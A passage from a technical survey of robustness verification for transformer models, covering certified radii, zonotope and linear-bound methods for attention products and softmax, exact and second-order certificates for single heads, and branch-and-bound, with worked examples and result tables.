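| Yelp, 1 layer | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

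As models get deeper, the certified radius shrinks quickly, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes. Most of that decline probably comes from looser bounds, not from more fragile models. The results also depend on an architectural change by Shi and colleagues, who removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. With standard normalisation, the certified radius of the one-layer Yelp model averaged about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 48% after the change.

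Shi and colleagues also used the radii to explain predictions, reasoning that a word with a small certified radius matters more to the model. They checked this on 100 SST sentences, scoring each word from 0 to 2 by how far its human sentiment label was from neutral. The words their bounds ranked most important averaged 0.57, and those ranked least important averaged 0.01. When words were ranked by gradient size instead, the averages were 0.47 and 0.40.

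### Zonotopes and DeepT

A zonotope keeps track of how numbers move together. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, it writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges independently over $[-1, 1]$. Two numbers that contain the same noise term are linked. Linear maps keep this form exactly, but multiplication does not, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes. If $x = x_0 + \sum_i a_i e_i$ and $y = y_0 + \sum_i b_i e_i$, then

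$$xy = x_0 y_0 + \sum_i (x_0 b_i + y_0 a_i)\, e_i + \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, e_i e_j$$

The first two parts fit the form. The last part contains products of noise terms, so the verifier computes a range for it and adds a new noise term that covers the range. In the example box, $x = e_1$ and $y = 1 + e_2$, so the product is $e_1 + e_1 e_2$ and lies between $x - 1$ and $x + 1$. The plane $x - 1$ is the average of the two lower planes, and $x + 1$ is the average of the two upper planes.

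Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built the verifier DeepT on zonotopes and defined zonotope enclosures for the dot product and the softmax. Ordinary zonotopes suit perturbations that change each entry independently, but to cover an $\ell_2$ ball in 256 dimensions they need a box whose corners are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes represent $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls directly.

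Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art. They also certified long sequences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, where checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Each non-linear step adds noise terms to the zonotope, and all later steps must carry them. A verifier can merge these terms to save memory, but this loses some of the dependencies between values.

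Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, judge that DeepT is much more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not certify more. This is compatible with the factor of 28 if that factor refers to the faster combined method. The combined method matched the fully backward one on the small models above, so the two would have to differ on other models, perhaps deeper ones.

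### Fitting the planes to the property

A plane with the smallest average error over the box may still be a poor choice for a particular proof. Suppose both factors depend on a single number $t$ between −1 and 1, with $x = t$ and $y = 1 + t$. The ranges are the same as before, but the product is now $t + t^2$, which never falls below −0.25. The lower planes become $L_1 = -1 - t$ and $L_2 = 3t - 1$, with minimums of −2 and −4. A mixture of three quarters $L_1$ and one quarter $L_2$ is constant at −1, so it gives a tighter lower bound than either plane alone.

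Huang and colleagues argue that whether a robustness proof succeeds depends on the error at the input with the smallest margin, which nobody knows in advance. Their verifier therefore adjusts the planes by gradient descent to raise the certified margin. They tried two families of planes.

The first family comes from a curved bound. Write $m_x$ and $m_y$ for the midpoints of the two ranges and $r_x$ and $r_y$ for half their widths. Huang and colleagues prove that among convex quadratic lower bounds on $xy$, the following has the smallest average error:

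$$L(x,y) = xy + \frac{r_y}{2r_x}(x-m_x)^2 + \frac{r_x}{2r_y}(y-m_y)^2 - r_x r_y$$

$L$ has an average error of $\tfrac23 r_x r_y$, compared with $r_x r_y$ for $L_1$ or $L_2$. Because $L$ is convex, its tangent planes never rise above it, so the verifier can choose any point of tangency and the bound stays sound. A concave quadratic gives an upper bound in the same way. But the verifier passes on only the tangent plane, which loses the quadratic's smaller average error. Even a plane tangent at the midpoint has an average error of $r_x r_y$.

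The second family consists of mixtures of the older lower planes, $(1-\alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the corresponding mixtures of the upper planes. All these mixtures have the same average error. Tangent planes cannot improve on them, because every valid linear lower bound lies at or below one of the mixtures throughout the box. In the running example, the tangent at (0, 0) is $-y - 0.5$, half a unit below $L_1 = -y$.

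Huang and colleagues tested one- to three-layer models on 60 Yelp and 50 SST cases, each a sentence with one perturbed word. Mixtures increased the average certified radius in every setting, by between 0.3% and about 10%. On the three-layer Yelp model with $\ell_2$ perturbations, the average rose from 0.1300 to 0.1415, and mixtures gave the largest radius in 58 of the 60 cases. Tangent planes reached 0.1356 on that model, but on the one-layer SST model they reached only 0.4306, compared with 0.4657 for the fixed planes. Checking one case at one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes.

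### BuFFeT

In their 2026 verifier BuFFeT, Liu and colleagues arrive at the same mixtures by a different route. They write the smaller of the two upper planes with a ReLU:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$$

Verifiers for feed-forward networks already have good linear bounds for the ReLU, such as the lower bound $\alpha z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which holds for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this lower bound into the formula gives $(1-\alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$. The fixed planes of Shi and colleagues correspond to $\alpha = 0$.

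The rule-based version of BuFFeT sets $\alpha$ to 0 if $U_1 - U_2$ can go further below zero than above it, and to 1 in the opposite case. If the verifier has only the ranges of $x$ and $y$, the distances above and below zero are always equal (the difference runs from −4 to 4 in the example). The rule therefore helps only when the verifier can narrow the range of the difference in some other way. The optimised version tunes all the values of $\alpha$ with Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train neural networks, and stops as soon as the certified margin is positive.

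Liu and colleagues compared the rule-based and optimised versions with a baseline, the combined method of Shi and colleagues, on ten models, with 140 tasks for each. Eight of the models were standard, with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. One word could move within an $\ell_1$ ball. With a single layer, all methods certified similar radii. In the best cases with six layers, the rule-based version certified 1.8 times the baseline radius and the optimised version 3.6 times. The best result on TinyBERT was about 2.7 times the baseline radius. The rule-based version did worse than the baseline in a few tasks, and the optimised version in one.

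The table shows the average time in seconds to find the largest radius that each method could certify on SST.

| Model | Fixed planes | Rule-based BuFFeT | Optimised BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across both datasets, optimisation took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline, because every step repeats the whole bound propagation. The improvement in margin can be small. At a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model, 100 optimisation steps raised the certified margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax relaxation raised it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%.

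### What separate bounds lose

Shi, Huang, Liu and their colleagues all bound each product separately and then add the bounds. They express the bounds in terms of the same input, so linear terms can cancel, but the errors from the separate products cannot. For example, suppose a query has entries $(x, x)$ and a key has entries $(y, -y)$, with $x$ and $y$ each between −1 and 1. The score is $xy - xy = 0$ for every input, but the fixed planes give a lower bound of −4, and no mixture of planes can prove a lower bound above −2.

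The query-key matrix $M$ of this head is zero, so a verifier that multiplied out $M$ first would show that the score never changes. But in GPT-2 small, that would replace the 64 products in each score with 589,824. A verifier that uses zonotopes can get the same result with less computation if it adds up the coefficients of each $e_i e_j$ over the whole score before enclosing them, since here they sum to zero.

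Every key is multiplied by the same query, so the scores are linked, and these links are harder to preserve. Suppose two keys are always equal, with a single entry $y$ between 0 and 2, and the query has a single entry $x$ between −1 and 1. Both scores are then $xy$, and each key receives a weight of 0.5. At the centre of the box, where the true product is 0, every mixture of upper planes gives 1 and every mixture of lower planes gives −1. A verifier that bounds the scores separately must therefore allow them to differ by 2, which would raise one weight to 0.881. A zonotope that adds a separate noise term for each score has the same problem.

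## How do verifiers bound the softmax and the weighted sum of values?

Once a verifier has bounds on a head's scores, it must bound the attention weights and then the weighted sum of values. Shi and colleagues treat the softmax as a chain of simple operations. Their verifier bounds each exponential, adds these bounds to get bounds on the denominator, and bounds the quotient. It uses the same kind of planes for the division, and for the later multiplication of weights by values, as it does for query-key products.

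The exponential is convex, so between two endpoints its graph lies below the chord joining them and above each of its tangents. Verifiers use the chord as the linear upper bound and a tangent as the linear lower bound. The reciprocal of a positive number is also convex, so the same method works for the division.

The numerator of a weight also appears in its denominator, and a verifier that ignores this loses a lot. For two keys with scores between −1 and 1, the numerator lies between 0.368 and 2.718 and the denominator between 0.736 and 5.437. These ranges alone would allow a weight of 3.69, although the true weight never exceeds 0.881. Bonaert and colleagues avoid the problem in DeepT by dividing through by the numerator:

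$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{s_l - s_j}}$$

This form contains only score differences, so a shift common to all the scores cancels if the verifier tracks how the scores vary together. DeepT also constrains the weights to sum to one, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

### Convex bounds on a single weight

Errors still accumulate in this form because the linear bounds on the exponentials widen the range of the sum, and the verifier must then bound the reciprocal over that wider range. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead derive curved bounds on the whole softmax weight. Their lower bounds are convex and their upper bounds concave, so a convex optimiser can use them directly.

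Their first pair of bounds keeps the sum and the reciprocal, and uses a straight line only where the curve bends the wrong way for the bound. The second pair takes the logarithm of the weight, which is minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator above. The logarithm of the weight is a concave function of the scores, so it can serve as its own upper bound, and only the conversion back to the weight needs a chord.

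For example, let two keys have a score difference between −2 and 2. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5, and the formulas give these bounds at that point:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the weight only | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Straight lines at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, sum and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved, logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

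The older linear upper bound is worse here than a constant. Wei and colleagues found the same on synthetic data, where the linear bound's average error was at least ten times the constant's for keys with small weights. They prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the other curved upper bound, but they prove the matching result for lower bounds only for two keys. For more keys, they offer two logarithmic lower bounds, one of which works better when a single key dominates.

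Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues use tangent planes to the curved bounds. This loses some precision, but the verifier approximates with a plane only once, after composing the steps. They tested the planes on three attention networks that they had trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). With every pixel allowed to change by 5/256 of its range, replacing the older linear bounds with the best of the new ones raised the share of 500 test images certified from 67.8% to 81.2% on the smallest network, from 30.0% to 71.6% on the middle one and from 13.0% to 41.2% on the largest.

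The effect was much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews, where the largest gain was 2.2 percentage points and there was no gain at the two smallest radii. No single bound was best everywhere. Across all the MNIST tests, the best single method certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, while running all four and counting a case if any of them certified it raised the total to 2,628.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

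The bounds above describe each weight without considering what it multiplies. The verifier needs a bound on the weighted sum, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute that bound directly with Vertex-Softmax. Suppose that a head reads from $K$ positions and that earlier steps have put each score in an interval $[l_j, u_j]$. Let $c_j$ be a lower bound on what the value at position $j$ would add to the margin if it had all the weight. Because weights are never negative, replacing each contribution by its lower bound is sound. The remaining problem is to minimise

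$$F(s) = \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

over all scores in their intervals.

Substituting $y_j = e^{s_j}$ removes the exponentials, and each $y_j$ now ranges from $L_j = e^{l_j}$ to $U_j = e^{u_j}$. Hold every coordinate except $y_i$ fixed, and write $A$ for the sum of the other $c_j y_j$ and $D$ for the sum of the other $y_j$. The objective and its derivative are

$$\frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}$$

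The sign of the derivative does not depend on $y_i$, so moving $y_i$ to one end of its interval never increases the objective. Repeating this for each coordinate leads to a corner of the box.

Only a few of the $2^K$ corners need to be checked. Let $\rho$ be the minimum of the objective. Then $\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,y_j$ is zero at the minimising point and nonnegative elsewhere in the box, so that point also minimises the sum. Each term contains only one coordinate, so $y_j = U_j$ at that point if $c_j < \rho$, and $y_j = L_j$ if $c_j > \rho$. Either value works if $c_j = \rho$.

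The value of $\rho$ is not known in advance, but the verifier can sort the coefficients and try each possible dividing line. There are $K+1$ candidates, one for each $m$ from $0$ to $K$, in which the $m$ smallest coefficients get their highest scores and the others get their lowest. With running totals, each candidate takes only a few operations, so sorting dominates the total work, which is of order $K \log K$.

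Take $c = (-1, 0, 2)$, with every score between −1 and 1. The candidates are:

| Keys at their highest score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | 0.333 |
| first | −0.574 |
| first and second | −0.342 |
| all | 0.333 |

The exact minimum is −0.574. Bounding each weight separately allows the first key's weight to be as high as 0.787 and the third's as low as 0.063, which gives a lower bound of −0.660. No set of scores produces both weights at once, because the first weight reaches 0.787 only when the other two scores are −1, and the third weight is then 0.106. Requiring the weights to sum to one does not rule out this combination, because the second weight could be the remaining 0.150.

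### Certified rates on attention-only models

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this step into a CROWN-style verifier called Vertex-CROWN. The verifier computes the score intervals with CROWN, bounds each query position with Vertex-Softmax, and adds the results. The table extends the earlier result for handwritten zeros and ones to other perturbation sizes, a model with 49 tokens and a classifier for all ten digits. All these models have attention but no feed-forward layer.

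| Classes | Tokens | Largest pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These rates count only images that the model classifies correctly. This hardly matters for the two-class models, which are over 99% accurate, but the ten-class model is 87.5% accurate, so its 12.9% corresponds to about 11% of all images. The rates are averages over two or three training runs. For the gain at 0.03 with two classes and 16 tokens, resampling the three runs gave a range of 39 to 67 percentage points.

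With ten classes, a certificate requires nine positive margins instead of one. At 0.03, Vertex-CROWN raised the average lower bound on the margin from −30.8 to −7.4, a large improvement but still far from a proof for most images.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared their verifier, Vertex-CROWN, with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient descent. On 24 synthetic four-token problems, Vertex-CROWN certified 15 in about 0.03 seconds each, and α-CROWN certified 12 in 1.5 seconds each. A branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per problem also certified 12, taking 268 seconds on average. On an attention block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more images than Vertex-CROWN when pixels could change by 0.03 (41.0% compared with 33.7%), but fewer when they could change by 0.05 (6.7% compared with 16.3%). Vertex-CROWN's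 gains are smaller on blocks that also have a feed-forward layer.

### Why score intervals are not enough

Vertex-Softmax gives the tightest bound possible from score intervals, but it can still combine scores and values that no single input produces together.

Suppose a fixed token has score 0 and value 0, and a second token has score $t$ and value $1 - t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. This time the verifier computes an upper bound on the output. As $t$ increases from −1 to 1, the second token's weight rises from 0.269 to 0.731 and its value falls from 2 to 0. The true maximum output is about 0.567, at $t \approx -0.567$. A verifier that stores the ranges of the weight and value separately multiplies the highest weight, 0.731, by the highest value, 2, and gets a bound of 1.462.

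Ataei uses a similar pair of tokens to prove that every method of this kind has the same weakness. If the token's score and value could vary independently over the same ranges, the larger bound would be exact. A method that uses only these ranges cannot determine whether the score and value vary independently, so it must return the larger bound either way.

In a small diagnostic test with one query position, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved the softmax step exactly and measured the looseness that remained. The total was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the weights and 0.048 came from treating the scores as independent.

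### A certificate with first-order error

Ataei develops two certificates for a single head, each with a proven limit on how far it can be from the true worst case. The first is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It gives each token its most favourable value and then finds the most favourable attention pattern. Each weight must stay within its own range, and the weights must sum to one. The absolute differences between these weights and those produced by the midpoints of the score intervals must add up to at most $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the width of the widest score interval.

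A greedy method solves the program exactly by moving weight from the least favourable values to the most favourable until it reaches a limit. To find the lowest output in the three-key example, it starts from equal weights, moves 0.270 from the third key to the first, then moves 0.184 from the second to the first, where the weight reaches its limit of 0.787. The resulting bound is −0.660, looser than the −0.574 from Vertex-Softmax. The greedy bound is never tighter than the Vertex-Softmax bound when both use the same intervals and values, because every pattern that the score intervals allow also satisfies the program's conditions.

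The linear program's advantage is that its bound exceeds the true worst case by at most $\Delta$ times half the spread of the values along the chosen direction. The same limit applies to Vertex-Softmax, because its bound lies between the linear program's bound and the true worst case. The formula for this limit does not include the number of tokens. Once the intervals are known, the greedy method handles a million keys in 1.4 seconds. If one key's lowest possible score exceeds every other key's highest by a margin $\gamma$, the error also shrinks exponentially as $\gamma$ grows.

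For small perturbations, $\Delta$ is proportional to the perturbation radius, so the error is first-order. The output also moves in proportion to the radius, so the error can remain a fixed fraction of that movement however small the region becomes. In the two-token example, let $t$ range from −0.1 to 0.1. The output can rise by 0.023 above its starting value of 0.5, but the linear program allows a rise of 0.077. With a range of −0.01 to 0.01, the output can rise by 0.0025 and the linear program allows 0.0075, which is still about three times the true rise.

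### A certificate with second-order error

A second-order error is proportional to the square of the radius, so halving the radius divides the error by four and halves it relative to the change in the output. With a first-order certificate, the same fourfold reduction in error requires quartering the radius.

Ataei achieves this with a relaxation that keeps the weights and the tokens linked:

1. It collects the token perturbations and the attention weights in one vector and introduces a matrix of variables that stand for all products of pairs of its entries. The scores and the head's output are linear in these variables.
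2. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every true matrix of products meets. A true one also has rank one, but the relaxation drops this condition because it is not convex.
3. It requires each weight to be at least the exponential of its logarithm. A convex set called the exponential cone expresses this condition exactly. For the opposite inequality, the relaxation uses a chord.
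4. It bounds the square of each weight by using the fact that the weight lies between its lower and upper limits.

The result is called a moment relaxation because the matrix can represent averages of products, or moments. Its proven error has three parts, which come from the chord, the product of the query and key perturbations, and the product of each weight with its own token's perturbation. All three shrink with the square of the radius. The chord error matters only for keys whose values can exceed the head's output, because putting extra weight on a low value cannot raise the output.

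The fourth condition is essential. In tests on synthetic heads, replacing it with a weaker one made the error almost first-order again. Ataei also proves that this relaxation's error cannot be better than second-order in general, using a head with two keys on which the error shrinks at that rate.

Numerical solvers return approximate answers. In a preliminary run on 60,154 synthetic problems, there were 230 cases where the solver's value was lower than an output the head could produce, so accepting that value as the bound would have given a false certificate. Ataei therefore computes a separate bound that remains valid when the solver's answer is inexact, and adds an allowance for rounding. The allowance is generous, but he notes that it is not a full proof in interval arithmetic.

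### Single heads of GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the certificates on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. As in his tests described earlier, the perturbation radius was a fixed percentage of each normalised token's length. The certificate bounds how far the head's output can go in the direction of its original output.

These certificates cover individual heads and do not show that GPT-2's prediction stays the same. The tests let the tokens at one head vary independently and stop at that head's output. In the full model, changing one word affects the inputs of many heads together, and later layers transform each head's output.

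The comparison with bound propagation used five input tokens per head. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the difference between the output's highest and lowest values in the region.

| Query token | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Linear program | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
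| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

For a fixed query, Ataei measured the errors against exact worst cases, which he computed with the fixed-query method described earlier. For a varying query, he measured them against the largest output a search could find, so these figures may overstate the errors. The second-order certificate was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. In this test, CROWN already used the convex softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues.

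With a fixed query, the certificate's error grew with the radius to the power 2.04, as the theory predicts. CROWN's error was more than four times as large and also grew at a roughly second-order rate, although nobody has proved that it must. That growth rate explains why CROWN beats the linear program at the smallest radii. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 optimisation steps changed the median ratio between its error and the certificate's by less than 0.1%.

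CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per problem, and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The second-order certificate took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. The certificate would take longer without a reduction that describes each token by 192 numbers instead of 768. The reduction loses nothing because a head uses only each token's query, key and value, which have 64 entries each. Even with the reduction, the matrix for five tokens has 966 rows.

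Larger perturbations also loosen the certificate. At a radius of 2%, its median error was 21% of the output's range across heads with inputs of five, nine or thirteen tokens. Splitting the score intervals tightens the certificate but takes more time. On one five-token prompt with a radius of 1%, a search with 24 solver runs per head reduced the median error from 8.7% to 2.0%.

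## How are attention and feed-forward layers verified together?

Ataei's certificates stop at the output of one head. To prove that a model's prediction stays the same, a verifier must also carry its bounds through the residual addition, the normalisation, the feed-forward layer and every later block.

### Following a bound through one block

Adding the attention output to the residual stream is a linear step, so it loses no precision if the verifier stores both terms as linear functions of the same input. Storing only a separate range for each term does lose precision. For example, if an entry $t$ of the stream lies between −1 and 1 and attention adds $-t/2$, the sum is $t/2$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges instead gives −1.5 to 1.5.

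Layer normalisation then divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the same entries as the numerator. For the vector $(a, 0, -a)$ with $a$ between 1 and 3, the standard deviation is $0.816a$, so the first normalised entry is always 1.225. A verifier that stores separate ranges for the numerator and standard deviation can only bound that entry between 0.41 and 3.67.

Wider input ranges force the verifier to relax more units in the feed-forward layer. A ReLU whose input lies between 0.5 and 1.5 is linear over that range and needs no relaxation. If looser bounds widen the range to between −0.5 and 2.5, the verifier needs a chord as its upper bound, and the chord lies up to 0.42 above the ReLU.

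The next block computes its queries, keys and values from the widened vectors. The average error of the planes that bound a product is proportional to the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the average error. This error compounds from block to block, which is one reason certificates weaken as models get deeper.

### Working backwards from the margin

A feed-forward layer and the residual connection around it both carry the same vector, and a backward pass keeps them together. Suppose the attention output at one position is a single number $h$ between −1 and 1, and the margin is $1.2 + h - \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$. Separate bounds would allow $h = -1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = 1$ at once, which gives −0.8. A backward pass instead replaces the ReLU, which has a negative coefficient, with its chord $(h+1)/2$:

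$$1.2 + h - \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\ge\; 0.7 + 0.5h$$

The right side never falls below 0.2, so the margin is positive. The pass also shows how much the attention output affects the bound. If $h$ comes from the two-key head with values 1 and −1, the values enter the bound with coefficients 0.5 and −0.5.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi do the same for a whole block. Write $h_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$ after attention. The backward pass through the classifier and the feed-forward layer gives a linear lower bound on the margin:

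$$m \;\ge\; \beta + \sum_i \gamma_i \cdot h_i$$

Each $h_i$ includes the heads' outputs. If a head at position $i$ put all its attention weight on position $j$, it would contribute $(W_O \gamma_i) \cdot v_j$ to this bound. The smallest value of that product over the perturbation region is the coefficient $c_j$ that Vertex-Softmax uses. The verifier solves the softmax step for each head and position, sums the results, and adds the smallest value of the remaining terms.

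This route solves the softmax step exactly but bounds the values and the feed-forward layer more loosely than ordinary CROWN does. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore use a hybrid that computes both bounds for each wrong class and keeps the larger one. This is sound because both are lower bounds on the same margin. The hybrid certifies an image if the larger bound is positive for every wrong class.

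They tested it on models with one block and no layer normalisation. The models classify Fashion-MNIST (small images of ten kinds of clothing) or greyscale CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). The table gives averages over five training runs with 100 test images each, and misclassified images count as uncertified. The margin columns average only over correctly classified images.

| Model | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | Certified, CROWN | Certified, hybrid | Margin bound, CROWN | Margin bound, hybrid |
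|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 heads | 0.01 | 70.8% | 45.6% | 48.4% | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 heads | 0.02 | 70.8% | 5.6% | 14.0% | −7.78 | −1.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 heads | 0.03 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 5.8% | −38.19 | −4.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 heads | 0.02 | 67.2% | 9.6% | 25.2% | −5.23 | −0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 heads | 0.005 | 34.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 heads | 0.01 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% | −6.04 | −1.52 |

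CROWN's margin bound on the four-head Fashion-MNIST model falls by about 9 when the pixel change rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and by another 30 when it reaches 0.03. A later block would receive input ranges that the first block had already widened in this way.

Keeping the better bound matters most for small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the hybrid improved on CROWN's bound for only 31% of the correctly classified clothing images. At 0.02, it improved on CROWN's bound for 99.7% of these images. The new route alone certified 70 of the 500 images at 0.02, the same number as the hybrid.

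On a similar model for handwritten digits, the hybrid took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Almost all the extra time went into bounding the scores, the values and the feed-forward layer. The exact softmax step took about 0.0002 seconds.

The method also finds the worst case for each position separately, although a single input must produce the scores at all positions. In a small diagnostic test with two positions and a residual connection, treating the positions separately accounted for 0.151 of a total looseness of 0.379. In another small test with a ReLU layer after attention, relaxing that layer left a gap of 0.625.

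### A sum of maxima instead of one joint maximum

Ataei explains more generally why bound propagation is loose. Suppose a computation adds $x^2$ and $y^2$, and the point $(x, y)$ lies in a disc of radius 1, so the sum never exceeds 1. A linear upper bound on $x^2$ must be at least 1 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so it is also at least 1 at the centre, where $x^2$ is zero. The same holds for $y^2$, so the two bounds add up to at least 2 at the centre. Each bound covers the worst case of its own operation, but no single input reaches both worst cases. Changing the slopes of the linear bounds doesn't help, because the argument applies to every slope.

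Ataei's result concerns the remainder of a computation, which is what is left after subtracting its linear approximation at the original input. For operations that each take one input and have constant upward curvature, a matrix $Q$ can collect all the curvatures. Over a ball of radius $\rho$, the remainder's true maximum and the lowest upper bound that separate linear relaxations can give are

$$\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(Q) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

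Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. The effective rank is the trace divided by $\lambda_{\max}$, and it is large when the operations curve in many directions.

The variance inside layer normalisation is an extreme case. Any one entry of a vector can take up nearly the whole perturbation radius, but the entries cannot all do so at once. Bounding the squares separately therefore overstates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of $d - 1$, which is 767 in GPT-2 small.

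To test the theory on trained blocks, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and followed the effect to the normalised tokens that a head in the next block takes as input. He measured the remainder along the direction to which that head is most sensitive. The 132 cases covered four pairs of blocks and all 12 heads in the later block of each pair. He used radii of 0.05% and 0.1% of the token's length for all four pairs, and 0.2% for three of them.

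The theory predicted that bounding operations separately would overstate the remainder by a median factor of 140, with a range from 33 to 722. The effective rank accounted for a median factor of 11. The rest arose mainly because terms of opposite sign cannot cancel when they are bounded separately. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as the predicted separate maxima. The cases ranked almost the same by CROWN's looseness as by the theory's prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The feed-forward activations and the products of attention weights and values contributed 79% to 92% of the predicted total.

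These factors apply only to the remainder, so CROWN's bound on a block's whole output is not necessarily 140 times too wide. A proof through several blocks still has to bound such remainders. Ataei's second-order certificate treats the operations within one head jointly, and he leaves extending it to whole blocks for future work.

### Splitting when there is no ReLU

Branch-and-bound splits ranges until the relaxations are tight enough. A ReLU is naturally split at zero, because it is linear on each side. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improves the choice of which ReLU to split, but its experiments include no transformers. No split makes the exponentials and products in attention linear.

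*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, a method for such nonlinear operations. It starts with ordinary bound propagation. If the margin bound is not positive, the verifier picks an input to a nonlinear operation and splits that input's range in two. For a product of a query entry and a key entry, it can split the range of either factor. It then computes a new margin bound for each part, discards the parts with positive bounds, and splits the others again until none remain or time runs out.

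GenBaB splits an input range at the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two parts. For example, for an exponential with inputs between 0 and 4, bounded above by a chord and below by the tangent at the middle of the range, the area is 81.6. Splitting at 2 reduces the total to 24.8, while splitting at 2.6 reduces it to 18.9, because the curve bends more at the upper end. For a product, splitting at the midpoint is best and halves the average error.

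Solving this small problem at every split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the answers in a table that the verifier can reuse for every input to the model. If one number feeds several operations, the method adds up their areas. To choose which number to split, it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much splitting each candidate would improve the margin, without running a full propagation for each one.

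Shi, Jin and their colleagues applied GenBaB to several kinds of network, including vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They report that it generally outperformed existing methods, with the largest gains on strongly nonlinear functions. They highlight a feed-forward network with sine activations, where the share of verified cases rose from 4% to 60%.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared Vertex-CROWN with the branch-and-bound search in α,β-CROWN, the tool that includes GenBaB. On a further 24 four-token problems, with 32 entries per token, the search certified 7, α-CROWN without splitting certified 6, and Vertex-CROWN certified 12. For attention, a tighter bound can therefore certify more problems than splitting a looser one many times.

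### Exact verification with sparsemax

An exact solver can avoid relaxation error by handling the whole network as one optimisation problem. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, did this for transformers that use sparsemax instead of the softmax. Sparsemax computes each weight from its score as

$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0)$$

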